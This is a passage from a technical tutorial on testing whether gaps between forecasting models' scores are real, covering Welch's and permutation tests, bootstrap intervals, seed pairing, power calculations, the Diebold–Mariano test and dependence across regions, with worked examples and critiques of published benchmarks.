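4. Find the degrees of freedom, which measure how much information the two standard deviations rest on. The formula is (v_A + v_B)² / [v_A²/(n_A − 1) + v_B²/(n_B − 1)], where v = s²/n. Here it gives 8.
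5. Look up the multiplier for a 95% interval with 8 degrees of freedom, which is 2.31. The interval for the gap is 0.05 ± 0.0115, or about 0.038 to 0.062.

The p-value is below 0.00001, so retraining would almost certainly not reverse the order of A and B on these regions and dates.

A p-value just under 0.05 is weak evidence that two models differ. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, compared two sets of five runs of the same algorithm, which learns by trial and error to control a simulated running robot. The 95% intervals hardly overlapped and Welch's test gave p = 0.031, even though the gap was only run-to-run noise.

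### The Time-Prompt comparison

Wang, Li and Lan (2025) adapted a language model to forecasting in *Time-Prompt* and compared it with several rivals over three seeds, at a horizon of 96 steps. On the electricity dataset ETTh1, the adapted model's mean squared error was 0.0061 lower than that of the runner-up, TimeCMA. They argued that the gap was robust because it exceeded the sum of the two models' standard deviations, 0.0044.

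The p-value depends on how the sum of the standard deviations, 0.0044, is split between the two models. If both had a standard deviation of 0.0022, Welch's test would give p = 0.03. If one model accounted for the whole 0.0044, p would be 0.14. TimeCMA scored 0.3825 ± 0.0036, so Time-Prompt scored 0.3764 ± 0.0008. The standard error of the gap is then 0.0021 and t is 2.9, but there are only 2.2 degrees of freedom because nearly all the noise comes from TimeCMA's three runs. This gives p = 0.09 and a 95% interval for the gap from about −0.002 to 0.015.

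Student's t-test, which assumes that both models are equally noisy, gives the same t but 4 degrees of freedom and p = 0.046. That assumption is doubtful when one standard deviation is more than four times the other. For this reason, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to evaluating programs that write code, recommends Welch's version as the default for small independent samples.

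The other comparisons are mixed. On a dataset of Chinese carbon emissions, Wang and colleagues describe gains over two rivals as well outside the variation between runs. This is true of the gain over TimeCMA (0.4736 ± 0.0104 against 0.5322 ± 0.0113, p = 0.003). But the gain over Time-LLM, which scored 0.4815, is smaller than one standard deviation of Time-Prompt's own scores. Even if Time-LLM's runs had all been identical, p would be about 0.3. None of this shows that Time-Prompt is no better than Time-LLM or TimeCMA, because three runs are too few to settle gaps of this size.

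### Permutation tests

A permutation test does not assume that scores follow a normal distribution. If two models are equally good, the labels A and B on their scores are interchangeable. The researcher therefore lists every way of dividing the scores into two groups of the original sizes and computes the gap for each. The p-value is the share of divisions with a gap at least as large as the observed one.

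With three runs per model, there are 20 ways to choose which three of the six scores belong to A. Even if every run of A is worse than every run of B, two of those 20 choices give a gap that large, the real one and the one that swaps A's scores with B's. The p-value therefore can't be below 2/20 = 0.10.

| Runs per model | Ways to divide the scores | Smallest two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0.33 |
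| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |

The permutation test on models A and B gives its smallest possible p-value, 0.008, because all five runs of B beat all five runs of A. A wider gap between the groups would not lower this value. Welch's test gives a much smaller p-value because it takes the size of the gap into account. With three runs per model, the Time-Prompt comparison could not have reached significance in a two-sided permutation test.

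The Mann–Whitney test, which replaces the scores with their ranks, has the same floor. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019) simulated thousands of comparisons and counted how often each test detected a true gap. With three runs each, the Mann–Whitney test never did, even when the gap was two standard deviations. Welch's test detected a gap of that size 37% of the time.

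In the same simulation, a permutation test detected that gap 59% of the time with three runs, although an exact two-sided test with three runs cannot reach significance at the 0.05 level. When the true gap was only half a standard deviation, the test found a difference in 30% of cases with two runs and 12% with three. These rates are close to 0.33 and 0.10, the smallest p-values an exact test can give with two and three runs, so the program probably did not count the observed division among the equally extreme ones. The paper's advice against using permutation tests with fewer than ten runs may therefore reflect the program more than the method. A researcher who samples divisions at random should add one to both the number of extreme divisions and the total when calculating the p-value.

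### Bootstrap intervals

To bootstrap the gap, a researcher draws five scores with replacement from each model's five scores, computes the gap between the two new averages, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of these gaps form the interval.

This interval is too narrow when there are few runs. Resampling treats the five scores as the whole population, which amounts to dividing by n instead of n − 1 in the standard deviation. It also omits the larger multiplier that compensates for estimating the standard deviation from so few runs. The interval is about 24% narrower than Welch's with five runs and about 42% narrower with three. In the example, it would run from 0.041 to 0.059.

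In 2018, Colas and colleagues measured how often statistical tests find a difference between two groups of runs from the same algorithm. They repeatedly drew the two groups at random from 42 runs. With fewer than ten runs per group, the bootstrap test found a difference about 10% of the time instead of the intended 5%. The rate for Welch's test was slightly above 5%.

Another comparison used two algorithms that did differ. With five runs each, the bootstrap interval excluded zero, while Welch's test gave p = 0.1. With ten runs each, both methods found a significant gap. The bootstrap was right at five runs, but a method that finds gaps too often will also find the real ones.

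A published bootstrap interval may not cover training noise at all. The intervals in *TinyCast* come from resampling the test settings, not the runs.

### Shared seed numbers

Many researchers train every model with the same list of seeds, such as 2021, 2023 and 2025, and some then treat the runs with equal seeds as pairs. Pairing helps only if the scores in a pair tend to be high or low together. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, gives the variance of the average difference over n pairs:

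Var(paired) = Var(independent) − (2/n) Cov(A, B)

With equal standard deviations s and correlation ρ, the variance of the mean difference becomes 2s²(1 − ρ)/n, the same reduction as for loss differentials. Sharma trained tax policies in a simulated economy with and without a universal basic income, using 22 shared seeds. The seed also fixed the economy's starting conditions, and the correlations ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. Under one training objective, the estimated change in a wealth inequality index was −0.039, with a paired interval of −0.052 to −0.027. Treating the runs as independent widened the interval to −0.097 to 0.018.

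Two different forecasting networks share much less. A seed fixes a sequence of random numbers, but the networks have layers of different sizes, so they use the numbers for different purposes. The third number may set a weight in the input layer of one network and in an attention layer of the other. A lucky start for one is no reason to expect a lucky start for the other, so ρ is probably close to zero. The order of the training data can still be a shared factor if the program draws it separately from the weights, and so can the data split if it changes with the seed.

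Pairing can widen the interval when there are few runs, although Bouthillier and colleagues recommend it when in doubt because they say it does no harm. A paired t-test on five pairs has 4 degrees of freedom instead of 8, so the t multiplier rises from 2.31 to 2.78 and, if ρ is zero, the interval is typically 20% wider. Pairing typically narrows the interval only if ρ is above about 0.3 with five runs, or about 0.6 with three.

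Pairing can work well when one model is a modified version of the other. *Online time series prediction using feature adjustment* (2025) compares one-step forecasts on ETTh1 from an iTransformer network and from ADAPT-Z, a method that adjusts such a network as new observations arrive.

| Seed | iTransformer | With ADAPT-Z | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.1270 | 0.1186 | 0.0084 |
| 2025 | 0.1228 | 0.1127 | 0.0101 |
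| 2026 | 0.1272 | 0.1175 | 0.0097 |

The second seed gave the lowest error for both methods, and the correlation between their errors is 0.98, presumably because each adjusted model starts from the corresponding unadjusted one. The paired test gives p = 0.003 and Welch's test gives p = 0.02. At 24 steps, the correlation between the same two methods was only 0.62, though an estimate from three pairs is very rough.

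In the four-region example, both models have the same shift in each run, so every paired difference is exactly 0.05 and the paired standard error is zero. Because this comes from the simplified numbers, Welch's test is the right choice for A and B.

### How many runs a gap requires

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a gap that really exists. Researchers commonly aim for 80%. If both models have standard deviation s and n runs each, the standard error of their gap is s√(2/n). A gap is significant if it exceeds about 1.96 standard errors. For the observed gap to pass this line 80% of the time, the true gap δ must lie another 0.84 standard errors above it, so δ = 2.8 × s√(2/n). Solving for n gives

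n ≈ 16 (s/δ)² runs per model

To detect a gap of 0.005 in the example, where s is 0.0079, each model needs 16 × 2.5 = 40 runs. The gap of 0.05 is ten times as large, so the formula gives a hundredth as many runs, or 0.4. The minimum number of runs needed to estimate a standard deviation is therefore enough.

Simulations by Colas and colleagues (2019) roughly confirm the formula. For a gap of one standard deviation, the formula gives 16 runs, and in the simulations Welch's test had a power of 55% with 10 runs and 86% with 20. For a gap of two standard deviations, the formula gives 4 runs, which is slightly too few, since the power was 77% with 5. When the formula gives fewer than ten runs, adding one or two corrects for this.

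Detecting many published gaps would take more runs than researchers usually make. *Rethinking Time Series Tokenization from a Frequency Perspective* (2026) reports mean squared errors for its own model, TimeFT, and for TimeMosaic under several seeds. The last column shows how many runs per model would detect a true gap of the reported size, δ, with 80% power. It uses the formula 8(s_A² + s_B²)/δ² because the two models' standard deviations, s_A and s_B, differ.

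| Dataset | TimeFT | TimeMosaic | Gap | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTm2 | 0.255 ± 0.003 | 0.256 ± 0.003 | 0.001 | 144 |
| ETTh1 | 0.417 ± 0.006 | 0.412 ± 0.005 | 0.005 | 20 |
| Weather | 0.232 ± 0.003 | 0.228 ± 0.004 | 0.004 | 13 |
| Electricity | 0.165 ± 0.004 | 0.170 ± 0.003 | 0.005 | 8 |

The number of runs needed also changes with the forecast horizon. Given the standard deviations that *Entropy Guided Dynamic Patch Segmentation for Time Series Transformers* reports for the EntroPE network on ETTh1, detecting a gap of 0.005 would take about 10 runs at 96 steps and 108 at 720 steps.

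These run counts are only as reliable as the estimate of s. Model A's five runs are compatible with a true standard deviation anywhere from 0.0047 to 0.023, so the number of runs needed could be anywhere from 14 to 340, rather than 40. In a 2018 example by Colas and colleagues, a gap of 0.9 standard deviations required 17 runs, but a five-run pilot that underestimated the standard deviation by 40% would have given 7. They recommend a pilot of at least 20 runs. A less demanding option is to plan for more runs than the formula gives.

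With too few training runs, a test can miss a real difference between models. *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) compared a new training method with four others using five seeds, and a Mann–Whitney test found no significant difference. A simulation that resampled those five seeds estimated the test's power to detect a competing method with worst-case results 1.5 times as bad. The power was 0.33 with five seeds, 0.69 with 10 and 0.84 with 15. When the experiment was repeated with 15 seeds, the new method beat all four others with p below 0.002.

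### The probability of outperforming

A user who will train each model only once may want to know how often a new run of B would beat a new run of A. Bouthillier and colleagues call this the probability of outperforming and estimate it as the share of pairs of runs in which B scores better. They pair the runs at random if there is no natural pairing, but comparing every run of A with every run of B uses the data more fully.

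In the example, B wins all 25 such comparisons, so the estimate is 1. Suppose a model C had an average relative error of 0.870 and the same spread as A. C would win 15 of the 25 comparisons with A, tie 4 and lose 6. If a tie counts as half a win, the estimate is 0.68.

Bouthillier and colleagues suggest two conditions for concluding that one model is better. They compute a 95% bootstrap interval for the probability that it beats the other model, by resampling the pairs of runs. The lower end must be above 0.5, so that chance alone is an unlikely explanation, and the upper end must be above 0.75, so that the advantage could be large enough to matter. The estimate can be below 0.75. They chose 0.75 because it separated noise from typical published improvements on their five tasks.

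For normally distributed scores with equal standard deviations, a 0.75 probability that a run of one model beats a run of the other corresponds to a gap of 0.95 standard deviations. A gap of one standard deviation is therefore a reasonable threshold for whether a difference matters, but a poor test of whether it is real. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend 29 runs per model to detect a probability of 0.75 with 95% power. The same formula gives 17 runs for 80% power.

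They simulated three ways of deciding whether one model is better than another, using scores modelled on their five tasks. A false positive here means declaring a winner when neither model is better, and a false negative means missing an advantage above the 0.75 threshold.

| Way of deciding | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|
| One run of each model | about 10% | about 75% |
| Averages of 50 runs, with a fixed minimum gap | below 5% | about 90% |
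| Probability of outperforming, 50 pairs | about 5% | about 30% |

The high error rate for averages comes from the minimum gap, which Bouthillier and colleagues set at about two standard deviations to match the average published improvement. That gap corresponds to a probability of 0.92, so the rule misses most advantages between 0.75 and 0.92 however precise the averages are. The threshold in a t-test on the same averages would depend on the noise and the number of runs, so the simulation isn't evidence against Welch's test.

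The method also needs more runs than most forecasting papers have. If B wins all five pairs, every bootstrap sample contains only wins and the interval has no width. But if the two models were equally good, one of them would still win all five pairs 6% of the time. With so few runs, a permutation test or Welch's test is better.

### Objections to testing with few runs

Five scores are too few to check whether they follow a normal distribution, and some training methods occasionally fail badly. Colas and colleagues found that Welch's test produced false positives in up to about 10% of cases, even with many runs, when one of two simulated score distributions was strongly skewed. They recommend requiring p below 0.01.

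A gap that is not significant does not show that two models are equally good, though some readers take it that way. Reporting an interval makes this mistake harder to make. The interval for the gap between Time-Prompt and TimeCMA, −0.002 to 0.015, includes zero but also includes a gap more than twice the reported one.

Significant gaps from small experiments tend to be larger than the true gaps. If the true gap between A and another model were 0.005, and the standard error with five runs each were also 0.005, only an observed gap above about 0.0115 would be significant. Anyone who published only the significant results would report at least twice the true gap. With very many runs, even a tiny gap becomes significant. Deciding beforehand on the smallest gap worth acting on, and comparing the whole interval with that value, deals with both problems better than a p-value does.

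Differences between runs may not matter beyond the test set. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained the same image classifier 60,000 times and scored each run on two halves of the test images. The best quarter of runs on one half were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the other. For fully trained networks, most of the spread between runs came from the limited number of test images and not from differences in quality.

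This result may not carry over to global forecasting models, where one set of weights can shift the errors in every region together. Researchers can check by splitting their regions or test dates in half and seeing whether the runs that do well on one half also do well on the other. Training noise can also be larger than sampling error. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), retraining a language model with only the seed changed produced about twice as much variation as the sampling error that papers usually report. The developers concluded that they had been reporting differences too small for their measurements to resolve.

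### Models with a single score

A deterministic model has no run-to-run noise, so the researcher compares the other model's average with a fixed number. The standard error is s/√n, and the degrees of freedom are n − 1. If a classical statistical method had a relative error of 0.885 in the example, its gap to model A would be 0.010. With a standard error of 0.0035, t would be 2.8 and p would be 0.047.

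*ECHO* (2026) corrects the forecasts of five frozen pretrained models using a component trained with three seeds. The correction reduced the mean squared error in all 90 combinations of dataset, pretrained model and seed. This is strong evidence that retraining the component does not change the direction of the effect, though the results cover only six datasets and are far from independent.

A model that involves randomness but ran only once is harder to judge, because its noise is unknown. The simplest approach is to assume it is as noisy as its rival. The standard error of the gap is then s√(1 + 1/n), again with n − 1 degrees of freedom. If model B had run once and scored 0.825, t would be 0.05/0.0087 = 5.8 and p would be 0.005. With five runs, p is less than 0.00001.

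The assumption can be badly wrong. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* retrained five architectures on four datasets with three seeds and measured how much faulty sensors worsened their forecasts. In 18 of the 20 combinations, the scores differed by at most 0.118 across seeds, but for PatchTST on Beijing air-quality data they differed by 2.113. It therefore helps to calculate how noisy the single-run model would have to be to explain the gap. B's standard deviation would have to be about 0.025, three times A's, for its single score to be two standard errors from A's average.

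Papers often report the spread only for their own model. *OrangeTree* (2026) gives averages over five seeds for three datasets but lists rivals' scores without a spread. On a weather dataset, its error of 0.234 ± 0.001 is eight standard deviations below the best rival's 0.242, so training noise probably doesn't explain the gap. On ETTh1, its error of 0.432 ± 0.008 is only 0.006 below the best rival's. Treating the rival's score as exact gives p = 0.17, and treating it as a single run with the same noise gives p = 0.53.

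*AROpt* takes its baseline scores from an earlier paper and describes using one fixed seed as a fair paired comparison. A single pair of runs can't show how much the difference would vary, although training the same architecture with the same seed may give both versions the same starting weights. Five additional runs on weather data are more informative. At 96 steps, the iTransformer network trained with the new method scored 0.163 ± 0.004, against a published 0.174. If the published score is one run with the same noise, p is 0.07. For a related network, iFlashformer, the scores were 0.160 ± 0.001 and 0.177, and noise would have to be many times larger to explain that gap.

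When both models ran only once, the noise has to be estimated from other runs. *TinyCast* mostly compares single runs and uses the range across its three repeated runs, 0.0009, as its measure of noise. A gap larger than that can still be noise, because the difference between two single runs is noisier than either score, and three runs give only a rough standard deviation, here about 0.0005. Allowing for both, a gap would have to exceed about 0.003 to be significant. For smaller gaps, finding out which model is better requires training both several more times.

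## Testing whether the gap would hold in other regions and periods

In the four-region example, model B's lead over model A looks certain given the variation between training runs but doubtful given the variation between regions. The gap of 0.05 in average relative error is ten times its standard error over five runs of each model. Subtracting B's relative error from A's in each region gives −0.10 in the North and +0.10 in the South, East and West. These four differences average 0.05 and have a standard deviation of 0.10, so the standard error of their mean is 0.10/√4 = 0.05 and t is 1.0. With 3 degrees of freedom, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 3.18, so the interval runs from about −0.11 to 0.21, and p is 0.39.

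Both t values are correct, but they apply to different ways of repeating the test. The t of 10 applies to retraining both models and testing them again on the same four regions, where B would almost certainly win again. The t of 1.0 applies to testing them on four new regions of the same kind. If two of those regions resembled the North, the models would tie, and if three did, A would win. More training runs can't settle whether B would win in new regions, because 100 runs per model would raise t over runs to about 45 but leave t over regions at 1.0.

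### Regions as a sample or as the whole population

An electricity company that serves only these four regions can ignore the standard error over regions. It doesn't need to generalize to other regions, so the differences between these four add no uncertainty to its average. Retraining and next year's weather still do. The company can also use A in the North and B elsewhere, which lowers the average relative error from 0.825 to 0.80. A's lead of 0.10 in the North is 20 times its standard error over runs, so retraining would hardly ever reverse it.

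A researcher who recommends B for other regions is treating the four regions as a sample, so the standard error over regions applies. If the gap varies across other regions as much as it does across these four, detecting a true gap of 0.05 with 80% power takes about 8 × (0.10/0.05)² = 32 independent regions. The multiplier of 8 is half the one for comparing training runs because each region supplies a paired difference.

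The calculation also assumes random sampling of regions. Researchers more often pick regions with long and complete records, and the interval doesn't cover any error from that choice. The 50 US states are the whole population of interest for a national health agency, but they count as a sample of one country for a claim about influenza forecasts in other countries.

In economics, Akgun, Pirotte and colleagues (2022) make a similar distinction in *Equal Predictive Ability Tests for Panel Data*. A test of the average difference over all units suits a study of units such as firms drawn at random from a large population, where no single firm is of special interest. Countries can matter individually or in groups, so an average over all of them may miss what a policymaker needs to know.

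### The Diebold–Mariano test

Whether B's lead would hold in another period depends on how steady it was from date to date. The standard tool is the test that Diebold and Mariano published in 1995, which uses the series of loss differentials. Let dₜ be A's loss minus B's loss at date t, d̄ the average of these differentials over T dates, and V their long-run variance, which allows for correlation between dates. The statistic is

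DM = d̄ / √(V/T)

With many dates, a test statistic beyond about ±2 is significant at the 5% level. The test works with any loss and with forecasts from any source, including an expert's guess.

If the differentials on different dates were independent, V would be their ordinary variance, γ₀. Forecasts several steps ahead overlap, however. A forecast from March for June and one from April for July both miss any surprise that occurs in May or June, so their errors are related. Forecasts from March and June, at the same horizon of three months, share no such surprises. For a horizon of h steps, the usual long-run variance therefore adds the covariances γₖ between differentials up to h − 1 dates apart:

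V = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + … + γₕ₋₁)

With few dates, the test still finds differences too often. In 1997, Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold proposed correcting this by multiplying the statistic by √[(T + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/T)/T] and taking the p-value from the t distribution with T − 1 degrees of freedom.

Suppose the differentials from 24 monthly origins have a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.10, and their correlation falls linearly with the time between origins, reaching zero at h months. V is then h times the ordinary variance.

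| Horizon in months | Statistic ignoring overlap | With long-run variance | Also with small-sample correction | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.45 | 2.45 | 2.40 | 0.025 |
| 3 | 2.45 | 1.41 | 1.27 | 0.22 |
| 6 | 2.45 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| 12 | 2.45 | 0.71 | 0.37 | 0.72 |

The same average lead is significant one month ahead but far from significant a year ahead, because 24 origins contain only about two non-overlapping year-long horizons.

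In real data, one has to estimate the covariances, and with few dates their sum can come out negative. *Comparing Forecasting Performance with Panel Data* (Qu, Timmermann and Zhu, 2023) uses the Newey–West estimator, which prevents this by giving less weight to covariances between more distant dates, but this weighting introduces some bias. In the example with a three-month horizon, V should be three times the ordinary variance. Newey–West would give 2.1 times with a maximum lag of 3 and 2.8 times with a maximum lag of 12. The longer lag reduces the bias but requires estimating more covariances from the same 24 values.

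Stopping at h − 1 dates can also be too early. If one model does better every winter, the differentials stay correlated for months even at a horizon of one month. Plotting the differentials is a useful check for such patterns before relying on the formula.

### Two sets of forecasts, not two methods

The Diebold–Mariano test compares two existing sets of forecasts. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of the field, notes that many researchers have used the test to compare models, although it was not originally meant for that. The review also lists extensions that deal with errors in parameter estimates and with nested models, where one model is a special case of the other.

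If each model was trained only once, the test cannot measure how retraining would change the result. In the earlier comparison of training runs, model C's average relative error of 0.870 is slightly better than model A's 0.875, but A's best run scores 0.865 and C's worst scores 0.880. If a researcher had only those two runs and a long, steady test period, the test would correctly find the forecasts from A's run more accurate. More test dates would make this result more certain, even though C is the better method on average.

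If several runs exist, the researcher can average each model's losses over its runs at every date and then compute the differentials. The test then compares typical runs of the models, with less variation from retraining than a comparison of single runs would have. Averaging the forecasts instead of the losses would test an ensemble.

### Why regions that share a shock are not independent evidence

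With many regions, it is tempting to put all the differentials into one test. Fifty regions and 24 months give 1,200 values, and a test that treats them as independent has a very small standard error. But a cold spell or a recession can affect the gap between two models in every region at once. Akgun and colleagues describe this with a simple model of the loss differential in region i at date t:

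ΔLᵢₜ = μᵢ + λᵢfₜ + εᵢₜ

μᵢ is the lasting difference between the two forecasters in that region. The common factor fₜ is a shock that reaches all regions on the same date, λᵢ is how strongly it affects region i, and εᵢₜ is the remaining variation. Averaging over more regions shrinks the part that comes from ε, if its correlation is only local. The part from f stays as long as the λᵢ don't average out to zero. When shared shocks dominate, the uncertainty of the average therefore falls with the number of dates and hardly at all with the number of regions.

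Subtracting the losses removes only the part of a shock that affects both models equally. If B handles cold weather better than A, a cold spell still shifts the loss differentials of all the series together.

Akgun and colleagues found such shocks when they compared yearly growth forecasts from the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) for 29 countries from 1998 to 2016. A standard criterion indicated six common factors in the loss differentials. When they measured loss by absolute error, the largest factor fell sharply in 2008, during the financial crisis, and peaked in 2010. In 13 countries, this pattern favoured the OECD's forecasts in the crisis and the IMF's in the recovery. Treating each country as independent evidence about 2008 would therefore overstate how much evidence there is.

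### Averaging the differentials within each period

The remedy is to reduce the panel of regions and dates to one series and then test that series:

1. For every region and date, average each model's loss over its training runs.
2. Subtract B's loss from A's. If the table reports relative errors, divide the result by the baseline's average error in that region.
3. Within each period, average the differentials over regions, with the same weights as in the table.
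4. Apply the Diebold–Mariano test to the resulting series, which has one value per period.

Suppose the four-region example covers six non-overlapping quarterly forecasts, and that in each quarter one shock shifts all four differentials by the same amount.

| Quarter | North | South, East and West, each | Average of the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 2 | −0.16 | 0.04 | −0.01 |
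| 3 | −0.08 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| 4 | −0.20 | 0.00 | −0.05 |
| 5 | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| 6 | −0.14 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

The North still averages −0.10 and the other regions +0.10. A test that treats all 24 differentials as independent gives a standard error of 0.024, t = 2.1 and p = 0.045, so B's lead looks significant. The six quarterly averages have a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.08, so the standard error of the mean is 0.08/√6 = 0.033. This gives t = 1.5 and, with 5 degrees of freedom, p = 0.19. The normal distribution would give p = 0.13, so the choice of distribution matters with this few periods.

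Qu and colleagues show that this approach is valid for any pattern of dependence between regions, as long as dependence over time fades and there are many periods. The researcher doesn't have to decide which regions are neighbours or how many common factors there are. Islam and Mohammed used the same idea when they averaged the marketplace differentials within each month. Some leaderboards cluster their tests by dataset for a similar reason.

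Akgun and colleagues derive the same test differently. They sum the covariances between all pairs of regions on the same date, and on nearby dates if needed, giving every pair full weight regardless of distance. This sum is algebraically the long-run variance of the averaged series.

The simulations used 2,000 panels for each combination of 10 to 100 units and 10 to 100 periods, with tests at the 5% level. When only neighbouring units were correlated, the test on period averages found a false difference in 6.95% of panels with 100 units and 30 periods. An alternative test that assumes correlation fades with distance found one in 9.9% of panels with 10 units and 10 periods, and in 6.25% of panels with 100 of each. When common shocks affected all units, the alternative test found false differences far too often, and larger samples didn't help. The test on period averages performed well unless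 there were very few periods.

The procedure requires a score that is an average of losses over dates, so it doesn't apply directly to a root mean squared error or a geometric mean over regions. For these scores, a researcher can resample whole periods, keeping all regions of a period together, and recompute the score each time. Ahnaf and Sarkar do this with twelve-month blocks for the Bangladesh drought forecasts.

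### Tests for groups of regions

Opposite differences can cancel out in an overall average. Akgun and colleagues therefore distinguish the overall hypothesis, that the average differential over all regions and dates is zero, from the clustered hypothesis, that it is zero within each of several groups of regions. The clustered test computes the average differential for each group, combines these averages in a way that allows for correlation between groups, and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution that has as many degrees of freedom as there are groups.

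In simulations, one forecaster had an advantage in half the units and the other had an equal advantage in the other half. The overall test found a difference about as often as it would by chance, as it should, because the average difference was zero. The clustered test found a difference in nearly every panel once the samples were large, but it needs many periods. With 20 periods and local correlation, the version of it that allows arbitrary dependence gave false positives in 8.55% to 9.85% of panels.

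For the growth forecasts, the differentials are the OECD's loss minus the IMF's, so positive values favour the IMF.

| Countries | Average difference in absolute error | Average difference in squared error |
|---|---|---|
| All 29 | 0.003 | −0.049 |
| G7 | 0.047 | 0.054 |
| The other 22 | −0.011 | −0.081 |

The IMF did better in the G7, and the OECD did better elsewhere. Neither the overall test nor the test for these two groups was significant. Separate tests for each country found a significant difference at the 10% level in five countries for absolute errors and three for squared errors. With 29 tests, about three such results would occur by chance if the two forecasters were equally accurate everywhere.

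Akgun and colleagues then let an algorithm sort the countries into two groups, and every clustered test became significant. This is weak evidence, because the algorithm formed the groups from the same differentials used in the tests. If 28 countries had no true differences and independent noise, putting the 14 highest averages in one group and the 14 lowest in the other would typically place each group's average about three standard errors from zero. Groups should be based on something other than the test results, such as geography or data from an earlier period.

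The same caution applies to the four-region example. Separating the North from the other regions is legitimate if the reason is the North's size and the researchers chose the split before seeing the scores.

### Tests for blocks of time

A ranking can also depend on the period. Qu and colleagues compared IMF forecasts from 1990 to 2019 with Consensus Economics surveys of private forecasters. For growth, they mostly found no significant difference, except at the peak of the financial crisis in 2008, when the IMF was more accurate. For inflation in the current year, the IMF was significantly more accurate. This advantage came mostly from its forecasts for countries outside the advanced economies and for advanced economies during the crisis. One year ahead, the two sources seemed equally accurate.

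Their method for short records divides the dates into blocks, averages all the differentials within each block and runs an ordinary t-test on the block averages. In principle, two blocks are enough. The method assumes that the blocks are independent and the block averages are roughly normal. The normality assumption requires many regions, with shocks that are not so widely shared that averaging fails to smooth them.

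In the quarterly table, the three blocks of two quarters have averages of 0.07, 0.01 and 0.07. Their mean is 0.05 with a standard error of 0.02, so t is 2.5. With only 2 degrees of freedom, the threshold for significance at the 5% level is 4.3, and p is 0.13. The example illustrates the arithmetic, but it doesn't fit the assumptions as well because it has only four regions and their shocks are fully shared.

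Another option is a sign-flip test. If the two models were equally accurate, each block's average could just as well have had the opposite sign. The test therefore computes the sum for every combination of signs, and p is the fraction of these sums that are at least as far from zero as the observed one. For the six quarterly averages, that is 14 of 64, or p = 0.22.

Qu and colleagues count only combinations with a strictly larger sum. With four blocks of the same sign, this gives p = 0. The observed combination should count too, as in a permutation test, which gives p = 2/16 = 0.125. A two-sided p-value below 0.05 then requires at least six blocks.

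### Many forecasts from one company and one summer

A large benchmark can make every difference between models statistically significant. *QUITOBENCH* (Xue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models on 1,290 series of application traffic from Alipay, a Chinese payment platform. Each model forecast every series in 18 configurations (three lengths of input history, three horizons and two ways of handling a series' five channels), giving 1,290 × 18 × 10 = 232,200 results.

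The most accurate model was CrossFormer, a neural network trained on Alipay data. Xue and colleagues compared it with each of the nine other models using a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the paired differences by size and checks whether the positive or the negative ones dominate. All nine p-values were below 0.001. Cohen's d, calculated here as the average paired difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences, was below 0.1 in absolute value for the six models closest to CrossFormer in accuracy.

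| CrossFormer compared with | p | Size of Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| PatchTST | 8 × 10⁻¹⁹⁷ | 0.028 |
| iTransformer | 9 × 10⁻²⁰² | 0.034 |
| TSMixer | 4 × 10⁻²⁰⁸ | 0.047 |
| Chronos-2 | 2 × 10⁻⁶⁶ | 0.067 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 5 × 10⁻⁹⁰ | 0.078 |
| TiRex | 3 × 10⁻⁸⁶ | 0.083 |
| DLinear | 3 × 10⁻²¹² | 0.122 |
| Seasonal baseline | 4 × 10⁻²⁰⁷ | 0.623 |
| Exponential smoothing | 9 × 10⁻²⁰⁸ | 0.669 |

The p-values don't follow the effect sizes. PatchTST has the smallest d but a far smaller p-value than Chronos-2. The Wilcoxon test responds mainly to how consistently one model wins, while a few series with huge errors can inflate the standard deviation used to compute d. CrossFormer probably beat PatchTST by a little on nearly every series and had more mixed results against Chronos-2.

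Xue and colleagues attribute the tiny p-values to their 232,200 results. That total covers all ten models, so a test comparing two models has at most 23,220 pairs. Each test appears to have used only 1,290 pairs, one per series, because the smallest p-value the test can give with that many pairs is about 2 × 10⁻²¹², and six of the nine reported values are close to this limit.

Even a count of 1,290 pairs overstates the amount of independent evidence if the series are related. The p-value for Chronos-2 corresponds to a difference of about 17 standard errors. If the paired differences had a correlation of only 0.06 between series, the design effect would be 1 + 1,289 × 0.06 = 78. The true standard error would then be almost nine times as large, and the difference would be just under two standard errors. A correlation of this size is plausible because applications on one payment platform probably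 share busy days.

The test data also cover little time. Xue and colleagues describe a test period of 23 days in July and August 2023, but their counts of forecast windows imply about 64 days for the hourly series. They score a new forecast at every time step, which produces about 16 million predictions per model, but these forecasts overlap heavily. At the longest horizon, neighbouring forecasts share 511 of their 512 steps. For hourly data, each of these forecasts covers 21 days, so even a 64-day test period has room for only three that don't overlap. Averaging the differentials over all series for each day would show how much evidence the test data provide about other periods.

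Small values of d don't show that the leading models are equally useful. Xue and colleagues call Chronos-2, PatchTST and iTransformer practically equivalent to CrossFormer, but CrossFormer's mean absolute error was 11% lower than Chronos-2's (0.279 against 0.314). The d of 0.067 means this gap is small compared with how much it varies between cases. Some of that variation is systematic. With 96 past steps as input, the neural networks trained on Alipay data had on average 25% lower errors than the pretrained models, but with 576 steps or more their errors were higher. These two comparisons are more useful than the overall average to a user who knows how much history is available.

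### Combining regions and runs

A researcher who wants to generalize to new regions and new training runs has to account for variation across both. The method depends on whether the regions share training runs.

A global model has one set of runs for all regions. In the four-region example, each run shifts the relative errors in all regions together, so retraining does not affect the differences between regions. The spread over regions therefore leaves out the run-to-run noise, and one has to add it:

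SE² = 0.050² + 0.005² = 0.0025 + 0.000025

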